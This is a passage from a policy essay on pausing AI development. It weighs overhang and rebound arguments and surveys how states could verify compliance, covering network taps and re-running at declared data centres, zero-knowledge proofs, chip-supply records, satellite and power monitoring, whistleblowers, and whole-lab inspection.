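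A jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level. When each system is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can find faults while the consequences are small and use models they have already tested to help check the next one. After a jump, researchers would face a much stronger system and have little experience of anything like it. Carlsmith adds that the rest of society would have had no chance to adapt.

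The size of the overhang depends partly on which resources accumulate during the pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did for AI chips between 2006 and 2021, it grows about 1.7 times during a two-year pause and 16 times during a ten-year one. Even a short pause could create a larger overhang than this, because the number of chips can grow much faster than their quality, and developers could connect chips they had bought for other purposes.

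*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides the potential for a jump into further investment, more efficient hardware and more efficient software. In this model, if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the jump's maximum speed, partly because developers could run more AI researchers from the start. Extra investment also increases that speed, so the model doesn't support racing.

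#### The reply: a pause slows the inputs too

The fullest reply is *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, when its author still broadly endorsed it. The essay notes that opponents of a pause must show both that researchers need to learn most of what they need from models close to superhuman level, and that the rebound after a pause would be so fast that researchers would end up with less useful time than without one. It sets the first claim aside and disputes the second.

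Progress at the frontier depends on chips, algorithms, software tools and skilled people. If companies cannot do large training runs, they have less reason to pay for any of these, so chipmakers expand more slowly, investors put less into research and fewer people enter the field. Much of the work also has to happen in order. Engineers cannot solve the problems of a very large training run until someone has tried a fairly large one, and a pause delays that experience.

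According to the essay, capabilities would therefore catch up only partly. It cites the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence that a pause would not leave developers with everything they needed for a sudden leap. This seems too confident. The shortage shows that chips were scarce while companies were racing, but it is weaker evidence of how many would be available after two years of companies buying chips they could not use for large training runs.

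Developers who pause also don't get stronger AI models to help with their research, which is another reason to expect them to restart behind where they would have been.

#### The counter-reply: a narrow pause leaves the inputs growing

The reply accepts that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others grew at their usual speed. Critics say this is the likely case. A pause on large training runs would leave existing models on sale, and these already earn a great deal of money. Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and keep paying researchers to make the models cheaper to run. New companies might even enter the market, because the leaders would have stopped advancing and newcomers would have time to learn what the leaders know.

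In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The model can show how much the delay left by a two-year pause depends on chip growth during the pause. This calculation leaves out the help that stronger models give to research and assumes that chip growth returns to its old rate afterward. If the stock of chips kept growing normally during the pause, research restarts at four times its original speed, and a year later the frontier is only about eight months behind where it would have been. If the pause halved the growth rate of chips, the frontier is about 17 months behind at that point. If the stock did not grow at all, the frontier is still the full two years behind.

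Those figures depend on assumptions, but they show that the reply and the counter-reply can each be right about a different policy. Limits on chip production would preserve most of the delay, whereas a limit on training alone could lose most of it within a year.

History offers only weak guidance. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none, but a reader's comment at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives a reason AI might differ. Progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. A leap would also face practical obstacles. Engineers may struggle to make a much larger cluster work as one machine, and the benefits of scaling may shrink when they go far beyond the size of any model they have worked with.

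#### A two-year pause with and without a rebound

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether a leading lab that stops larger training runs would later resume at its old rate or catch up completely. Suppose, for example, that AI becomes dangerous after 24 more months of progress at today's speed, and that a two-year pause starts today. Any catching up after the pause takes six months.

In a full rebound, the frontier is back on its original path at month 30. In a half rebound, it has made up 12 of the 24 lost months by then and continues at the normal speed. With no rebound, it resumes at the normal speed without making up any lost months. The "final stretch" in the table is the last 12 months' worth of progress before the danger point, when researchers have the most informative models to study.

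| Case | Danger point reached after | Time in the final stretch |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 months | 12 months |
| Two-year pause, full rebound | 29 months | 2.4 months |
| Two-year pause, half rebound | 36 months | 8 months |
| Two-year pause, no rebound | 48 months | 12 months |

A full rebound turns a two-year pause into a delay of about five months, and costs researchers nearly ten months with the best models. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much more they learn at the end. Let a month in the final stretch be worth w earlier months. With a full rebound, researchers get 26.4 early months and 2.4 late ones, compared with 12 of each if nobody pauses. The pause gives them more useful time when

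26.4 + 2.4w > 12 + 12w

which holds if w is below 1.5. For a half rebound the limit is 4. With no rebound the pause is better whatever w is. All this counts a month of safety research during the pause as equal to any other early month, which is generous if researchers run out of things to learn from the old models.

The speed of the rebound matters as well as its size. If a full rebound takes two years instead of six months, the limit for w rises from 1.5 to 3. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* also argues that safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year at most, which it considers unlikely.

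The effect of a pause also depends on how far away the danger is. If AI would become dangerous in 12 months, even a full rebound postpones the danger by 14 months. If the danger is 48 months away, a full rebound leaves the date unchanged and the final stretch passes at normal speed, so the pause gains only two years for society to prepare for AI it already has. The worst case is in between, such as when the danger is 30 months away. A full rebound then reaches it on the original date and still cuts the final stretch to 2.4 months. The opponents' case is therefore strongest when a pause ends suddenly, leaves chip supply unaffected, and is followed by enough catching up to carry AI all the way to the danger point.

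#### Ending the pause slowly

A gradual restart would reduce the jump. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for mechanisms that take overhang into account and move the world slowly through the critical window, the range of capabilities in which efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. Its proposals include taxes that regulators could adjust as evidence came in. Such mechanisms would put the delay where an extra month helps most, provided that regulators could recognise the window.

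Critics doubt that governments would manage it. Chips would have accumulated during the pause, so even a phased restart could make compute available faster than it otherwise would have been. Companies would lobby for a quick end, and a close rival would strengthen their case.

Governments might also make the opposite mistake and extend the pause for too long. If they expect a jump when it ends, they have a reason to put off ending it, but chips and methods keep accumulating, so the expected jump grows. Opponents argued in 2023 that this was one way a short pause could become indefinite. They pointed to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on older nuclear reactors in 2011 led to a complete phase-out. Some thought an indefinite pause would be worse than a brief one because only a very powerful international authority could maintain it.

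### What perfect monitoring could answer

If inspectors knew where every chip was and what it was running, they could show a careful leader whether the other parties had slowed down, which would address the fear of losing to a cheater. But a country that never joined would break no rule by not slowing down. The parties could use monitoring to see how quickly that country was gaining on them, but they would still have to persuade it, coerce it or end their own slowdown.

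Even perfect monitoring of chips would not prevent people from finding better algorithms. Inspectors could measure how much capability developers can now get from the permitted compute, and regulators could lower the limit to match. This would work as long as the limit stayed above the computing power of the machines that ordinary people and businesses use.

The move to other research directions is harder to address, because everyone involved could be obeying the rule. Inspectors might see that a company was running an unfamiliar kind of system but be unable to tell whether it could lead to something dangerous. Even if they recognised the danger, regulators would still have to extend the rule before the work had gone too far.

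Governments could use monitoring to measure the overhang of chips accumulated during a pause and to check that each party restarted at the agreed speed, but monitoring could not make the parties agree on that speed. They would probably find it easier to agree on the stages of the restart before the pause began, because by the end each party would know what it could gain by restarting quickly.

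## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Suppose two countries agree that certain data centres may run approved models but may not train new ones. Each declares its sites, and the other wants to know whether the chips inside do only what the agreement allows. Neither will show the other its models, code or customers' messages, so the check has to establish whether a site complies without revealing them. The technical literature calls the party that owns the chips the prover and the party that wants proof the verifier.

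*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by Cankaya in June 2026, describes in detail a system that engineers could add to existing data centres without new chips. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and he calls the design a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

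Cankaya plans for two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, but he assumes that a state that cheats will want to hide it. This makes the defence much easier, because the verifier needs to catch a hidden programme only once.

He doubts that totals such as the FLOP used for a training run or the share of compute that goes to training are enough. A country could report both correctly and still run a forbidden model. He wants a record detailed enough to identify every forward pass (a single pass of an input through a model).

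### Recording the traffic

Engineers first group the chips into units that can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables. For chips that serve customers, a unit could be as small as a few hundred chips. They fit each cable with a network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can be fitted to any AI data centre at several levels of its network. Taps are already common elsewhere. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator, for instance, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic.

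The tap sends the verifier hashes of the traffic rather than the traffic itself. A hash is a short code computed from data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from a hash or find different data that produce the same one. Both sides store the hashes. If the prover later alters its records, they will no longer match the hashes.

The prover may worry that the verifier's tap is leaking secrets along with the hashes. A glass splitter therefore sends a copy of the tap's output back to the prover, who computes the same hashes and checks that they match. The prover's own equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that nothing else has changed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues,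 2026) applies this approach to all traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can inspect under a microscope. Cankaya justifies this by pointing to arms control researchers, who spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust to check nuclear warheads. He says they failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

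The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of traffic was. One entry might label a stretch as the answer to a customer's question, and another might label one as a file download.

### Re-running a sample

Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must deliver the matching data to a guarded room inside its own data centre. The room's only connections to outside networks are the controlled links for questions and verdicts. It contains at least three small computer clusters with hardware and software from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.

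Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, then reruns the declared model on the same input. It may need a fast commercial chip for this, but the chip doesn't have to be trustworthy. A simple, secure computer gives the chip the input but not the output the prover claimed, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy the expected answer. The secure computer then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

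Other software checks whether the agreement allowed the work, for example by comparing the model against an approved list. If all the clusters produce the same result, that result leaves the room through the same kind of double-checked link as the hashes. When nothing is wrong, the message might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

An AI model's output is hard to reproduce exactly because chips round their results as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides a model among chips, and how many requests a chip handles together. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that software can reproduce the rounding exactly if the operator records these details and avoids operations whose order is unpredictable.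 The software imitated several types of NVIDIA chip, so the verifier doesn't need identical hardware. Cankaya demonstrated it on a small model, Qwen3 4B, and had not optimised it for speed.

### What a match proves

A match shows that the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input. It also limits what the output could secretly contain. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a related proposal, makes this limit measurable. It argues that the better an allowed computation predicts each piece of output, the less room remains for sending out the results of undeclared work. An exact match leaves almost no room in that piece, while an approximate match leaves some.

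A match doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, because taps record only what crosses the boundary of a unit. Cankaya would therefore compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time available. He also describes clearing a machine's memory by having the verifier fill it with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces back. This would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole unit and hours for its solid-state drives. Guards and sensors would have to ensure that no information left by radio or through the power lines. None of these checks would reveal an undeclared data centre.

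A match also does not show that the approved model is safe. Checking a model against a list is simple, but it takes judgement to decide which models belong on the list and whether someone is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the sampled work and return a very short answer. He leaves open how well they would resist attempts to deceive them.

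Training is harder to check than the use of finished models, which matters a great deal for a slowdown. A large training run joins thousands of chips, so the monitored unit might have to enclose the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the connections between chips, but these carry far more data, and engineers don't yet know whether they could do that quickly at a realistic cost. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical method for verifying training exists, and that rules based on training compute rely on companies' own reports. They propose a cryptographic method to fill the gap.

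The design therefore suits a full pause on training better than a speed limit. During a pause, the verifier could look for any work that the approved models do not account for. Under a speed limit, some training would be legal, so the verifier would have to check its details.

A mismatch can also mean several things. If the prover cannot produce data that fit the hash, it has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have made an error, for example because a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. If the clusters disagree with each other, no verdict is released and an investigation begins.

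Innocent faults could become a serious problem at scale. If one honest re-run in a thousand failed and the verifier made 3,000 checks a day, it would get about three false alarms daily. Treating each as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely ignoring them would let a cheat blame real violations on faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for common faults and agree beforehand on how to investigate them, but he has not designed the investigation procedure.

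### How many checks are enough

Re-running all the work would need roughly as much computing as the work itself, so the verifier takes a sample. Suppose it re-runs 1% of the recorded units of work, where a unit might be one request to a model. A violation spread over k units escapes only if the sample misses every one of them. If each unit has a 1% chance of selection, independently of the others, then

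chance of catching the violation = 1 − 0.99^k

The middle column below assumes that re-running a forbidden unit always exposes it. The last column assumes that re-running exposes it only half the time, which reduces the effective sampling rate to 0.5%.

| Units of work in the violation | Chance of catching it, perfect re-runs | Chance of catching it, re-runs that work half the time |
|---|---|---|
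| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.8% |

The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on the verifier selecting units independently. If the verifier instead selected 1% of hours, and all 500 forbidden units ran within one hour, that chance would be 1% rather than 99.3%. The last column also assumes that one unsuccessful re-run does not make the next more likely to fail. If the same trick defeats every re-run, a larger sample does not help. The prover must also be unable to predict or influence which units the verifier picks.

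The simplest taps hash traffic without identifying where one file ends and the next begins, so the verifier has to request long stretches of it. A good manifest is useful partly because it lets the verifier request single items instead. A sample of a given total size is more informative when it is made up of smaller items.

Cankaya calculates how much forbidden work could remain if every check in a sample passes. After 300 clean checks, a verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work broke the rules. After 3,000, the figure is 0.1%. These figures hardly depend on how much work the data centres do, so large fleets need few checks for their size.

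But 0.1% of a large fleet is still a lot of computing. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests, or the daily work of about 200 chips. If only 500 of the day's requests were forbidden, the chance that 3,000 checks would include one of them is about 1 in 11,000. Re-running 1% of all requests would almost certainly catch at least one, but would take 170 million re-runs a day.

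A few thousand checks could expose a violation that uses a substantial share of the chips, but would probably miss brief misuse of an approved model. For a slowdown, the larger violation is usually the one that matters, although a secret training run on hundreds of chips could still matter if better methods made the resulting model powerful enough.

Statistics cannot determine how much hidden work is acceptable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives an example from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

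### Features inside chips and devices attached to them

Network taps with re-running are only one way to check declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One layer is built into the chips, and two use separate devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. The working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

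#### Inside the chip

Security features inside a chip could give the most detailed view of what it is doing. Secure boot makes a chip check its software before starting. Confidential computing runs work in a protected area of the chip, and the chip can sign a statement about which software it has loaded there. Some processors and AI chips already have these features. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Lucid Computing is building software for these protected areas that would give a yes-or-no report on whether a particular model is running or whether a chip is being used for training.

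The verifier then has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages its secret keys, which is hard when the chip belongs to a rival. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting held by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, adds that the features usually give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. Today's versions are also generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models take up several terabytes of memory. Countries might have to replace older chips that lack adequate security.

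Cankaya recommends putting much less effort into chips that rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more open to chip features and list the hardware research needed to make them dependable.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed using chip design to restrict training, rather than to report it. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* includes interviews with two of the researchers, who have in mind a halt of perhaps ten years. The idea remains a proposal, and it would also have to deal with the training chips that companies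 already own.

#### Beside the chip

Cankaya starts with the cables that leave each unit. Baker and colleagues would instead tap the data moving between chips, which could reveal more about training. Some versions of their approach would work with existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Analog sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as electricity use. From these measurements, the verifier estimates how much computing took place and compares it with the amount the prover declared. If the estimate is much higher, the excess needs explaining. The verifier would also re-run parts of the declared work, because a declaration could give the right amount of computing but misdescribe what it was used for.

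Sensors provide less detailed information than taps, which could be an advantage in an international agreement because a power reading is less likely to expose a valuable secret. Verifiers would still need to know how much power each type of work should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

#### Why independent layers help

The layers can fail for different reasons. A chip's signed statement may be false because someone compromised the factory, but an outside power meter doesn't depend on that factory. An employee may report a secret project that neither device detected. Baker and colleagues think that each complete layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

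Suppose three layers each miss a certain violation half the time. All three miss it only one time in eight if their failures are independent, but they may all miss it half the time if they rely on the same faulty component. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the verifier also knows what they have in common. Cankaya's three clusters come from different suppliers to reduce the risk of such shared failures.

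Several layers of monitoring also make it harder for a country to prepare to cheat. Cankaya warns that a country could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment and act only when it was confident of success. With several layers, it would have to defeat all of them at once, every time.

### What engineers have built

The most substantial recent prototype is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular reply, without revealing the private data behind that claim. A mature version could replace Cankaya's guarded room, because the verifier's equipment would never handle the prover's data.

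Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the developers' results from testing FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). On one NVIDIA H100 chip with 24 processor cores, the system proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes, and one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests.

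Proving a reply takes much more GPU time than producing it. In its developers' tests, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time per request as standard software running the same model, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. That would be unacceptable for every reply, but it is far less of a problem if only a sample is proved. At the reported speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours.

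Earlier systems were much slower. zkLLM, which Cankaya cites, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 2.5 tokens per second. FlashProve is roughly 40 times faster on a model with somewhat more active parameters, although it uses a newer chip. Cankaya calculates that even with zkLLM, 100 chips out of his fleet of 200,000 could produce 11,000 proofs a day. If none of those proofs revealed a violation, there would be 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules.

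FlashProve's main limitation is that its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies usually run models with rounded decimals. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. An honest company running the ordinary version would therefore fail a strict check. The system can allow some deviation, but then the proof guarantees less. Cankaya lists exact proofs for rounded-decimal calculations as an open problem.

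The FlashProve software also needs further checking. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to establish that the method is secure, but they do not promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code match exactly. Anthropic describes the release as research that it will not maintain, and has announced no plan to build it into Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. For now, FlashProve can show which model answered a request, but not whether the same company is training another one.

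Other groups have tested smaller pieces. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a re-running prototype that deals with unpredictable outputs, and two other researchers described early measurements of how much power AI chips use for different kinds of work. Cankaya describes another demonstration, in which an AI inspector used readings such as power and temperature to distinguish training from ordinary use and estimate a model's size. Amodo has begun experiments with clearing memory and is testing whether simple optical splitters work at the connection speeds used inside AI clusters.

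Several essential parts do not exist yet. Engineers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but an agreement between rival states would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a timed question sent over a network can reliably tell whether data are in one server's memory or another's. Power filters good enough to block hidden signals are available, but people mostly assemble and test them by hand, so installing large numbers of them would be hard.

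### Research programmes and timescales

A few small teams are doing most of this work, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026, in TIME) describes them as "a small group of engineers". In May, Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. IFP estimates that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the May workshop, so interest extends beyond the people already in the field.

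Hardware is one of the main obstacles to testing verification devices. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for testing prototypes can cost tens of millions. IFP recommends a public-private consortium that would create shared test sites with equipment from AI and cloud companies. Teams could tamper with devices there and even break them without putting a working data centre at risk.

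The consortium would also offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as recognising a type of work from power readings. In a larger contest, each team would receive a cluster using less than one megawatt, sign mock agreements with the other teams and run real AI work. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being detected or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the equipment against people with a reason to defeat it, which ordinary laboratory tests rarely do.

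After that, IFP wants the consortium to build a pilot data centre that combines the successful parts at an acceptable cost. It also wants research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's would be modelled on Project Vela, through which the United States developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

IFP recommends that the government's AI testing centre lead the consortium together with industry, and that the centre receive at least $84 million a year, up from its current $10 million. IFP says the consortium could start with charitable money alone, but expects government involvement to be crucial for getting rival companies to cooperate.

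Estimates of how long this will take are rough. Harack and colleagues expect a few years of serious effort, which would have to cover building special-purpose hardware, installing it in data centres, and setting up a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya's figures are design requirements rather than forecasts. Engineers should be able to deploy the system within weeks or months, and it should add less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware.

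Baker and colleagues say states could "eventually" become confident in all six layers, but expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Researchers at the May workshop thought real-time proofs for frontier models were increasingly plausible in the coming years.

If governments wanted an agreement sooner, they would have to use cruder methods, which IFP expects to include large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. David (in Somerville) (2026) similarly concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's overview from December, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean turning data centres off, and that verification tools would allow them to be turned back on. Better tools would therefore make a slowdown less disruptive, because people could keep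 using existing models while training stopped.

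## Finding undeclared computing and research

A country that wanted to catch up during a slowdown would probably do the work at a site inspectors didn't know about. Inspectors can tap networks and re-run computations to check what a declared site did, but these methods can't detect a secret laboratory or a small team trying a new method on old chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored sites within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They then consider how each job changes as a violation requires less compute. Inspectors check the chips in a monitored building individually, so it matters little whether a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips or 1,000, and as a last resort they can cut the power. New chips come from a handful of factories. Hidden chips,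 however, could be in any building large enough to hold them, and there are far more small buildings than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips becomes intractable first. Yet the eight proposals they compared contain more kinds of measures for monitored sites than for either of the other jobs.

If inspectors track every new chip from the day an agreement starts, the hidden stock cannot grow, so they only have to find a fixed number of ageing machines. This applies only to specialised AI chips, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

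### Chip supply records

Sales records can show how many chips exist and who bought them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

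Governments could account for more chips by ordering chip companies to disclose their customer records. The AI Futures Project relies on such records, from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, in its estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that its planners think a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared projects. But during a full pause the declared projects would not advance, so even a slow covert project could catch up.

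Customs and bank records would add some evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for regions that import more advanced chips than their declared sites need, and having banks flag unusual purchases. Both checks are weaker against older chips and chips made domestically. According to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*, American officials already hide tracking devices in packaging or inside servers, and resellers in China check for them.

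Supply records can in principle expose a project of any size, but counting errors hide small ones. An error of 0.1% in a count of 20 million chips is 20,000 chips.

### Satellite and thermal images

Data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, which is often visible from above. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use, and combines this with permits and company statements. Using public sources, Epoch has identified facilities that house 15% of frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large ones.

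Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Analysts also have to know where to look, and Epoch says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. Epoch adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it.

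Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask, though they accept that the choice of site and cooling system could conceal some of it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's satellites can detect when a data centre begins operating. SatVu sells these images to investors who already know where the building is, and monitoring a known building is much easier than finding a secret one.

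Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a country that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. The 300,000 chips missing under the AI Futures Project's estimate would fill 60 such clusters. Existing buildings could also hold them, since the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than rely on finding buildings.

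### Electricity use

Electricity use can also be a sign of undeclared computing. Inspectors could install meters, or intelligence services could obtain data from the grid. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to check whether the growth was exaggerated. That comparison covers a whole economy, and Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

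A cluster of 5,000 H100s would use about 5 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,000 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is too little to help find a secret site. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as those from a year earlier, so a site with chips three years newer could do about four times the work on the same electricity. Good control of new chips would keep a secret project from getting most of this improvement.

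### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

Whistleblowers can expose a project too small for satellites to find. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The firm paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

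Those three people had a legal system to protect them. An employee of a secret government project might go to prison, or worse, for reporting it, and the government could block the message. Baker and colleagues note that ordinary secure messaging does not protect someone whose computer is compromised or whose employer is watching through a camera. They suggest that employees visit a building guarded by the verifier, and that everyone stay for the same length of time so that nobody stands out. This would help at declared sites, but a government would be very unlikely to send employees from a secret site.

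A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if it involves many people. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 staff then has a 99% chance of exposure within the year, but one with 50 has a 40% chance. The true chances would probably be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and all of them would fear the same punishment. If AI systems did more of the research, a project would need fewer staff, which would lower the chance of exposure further.

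Intelligence services can look for an undeclared project by intercepting messages, recruiting informants or noticing that a specialist has vanished from public work. They have found secret weapons programmes this way, but AI research leaves fewer physical traces. Its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

A tip is more useful if inspectors can follow it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 1997 nuclear protocol that lets inspectors search for undeclared material in some countries. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone further by giving one another the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the inspected country can't refuse. No country has ever demanded one. These precedents show that governments will agree to intrusive searches, but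 not how often such searches would detect secret AI projects.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with human inspectors and no new technology. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, each country would place inspectors inside the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing.

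Companies already keep many of the records inspectors would need. They log experiments and, according to AI Frontiers, most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI agents search these records for possible violations, then investigate what the agents find. To enforce a limit on automated AI research, for example, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or measure how much a model improved after its main training.

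AI Frontiers argues that this could support many years of delay, during which engineers would build better tools. It compares the plan to nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads. That history is evidence that rivals can accept inspectors at sensitive sites. But New START, the most recent of those treaties, allowed 18 highly structured inspections a year, mostly to count specific hardware. Deciding whether an unfamiliar experiment is safety research or capability research takes more judgement than counting warheads.

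#### Whether technical work must come first

Others think governments will accept verification only if it protects secrets, and that the technology for this needs years of work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers one part of the problem, proving that chips are running only finished models. Its writer gives several standards, any of which would make them confident in such a system, such as accounting for more than 95% of a site's computation, but knows of no prototype that meets any of them. *If you can't trust then verify* also warns that many parts of the technical design it describes need extensive work.

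The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a short account of Scher and Thiergart's work, falls between these positions. It says that countries could begin inspecting data centres in person almost immediately, but that chips able to resist tampering by a state still need research. How soon monitoring could start therefore depends largely on how much secrecy governments are willing to give up. They could start soon if they let a rival's inspectors read their companies' code, but otherwise they would have to wait for the chips to be developed.

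AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets are poorly protected anyway. Employees change jobs, discuss breakthroughs in company chat rooms and may work for foreign spies. This makes the commercial loss look smaller, but inspectors could still pass what they learned to a secret project at home. Carlsmith has the same fear about joint approval of new systems.

#### What the inspectors would not see

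Inspectors inside known companies could not see a military laboratory, a data centre in a third country or a company that had never registered as an AI developer. An employee could also take an idea home. AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden projects, with the limits already described. If a country refused access, AI Frontiers would fall back on export controls and sabotage, which might slow a rival but would not show what the rival was doing.

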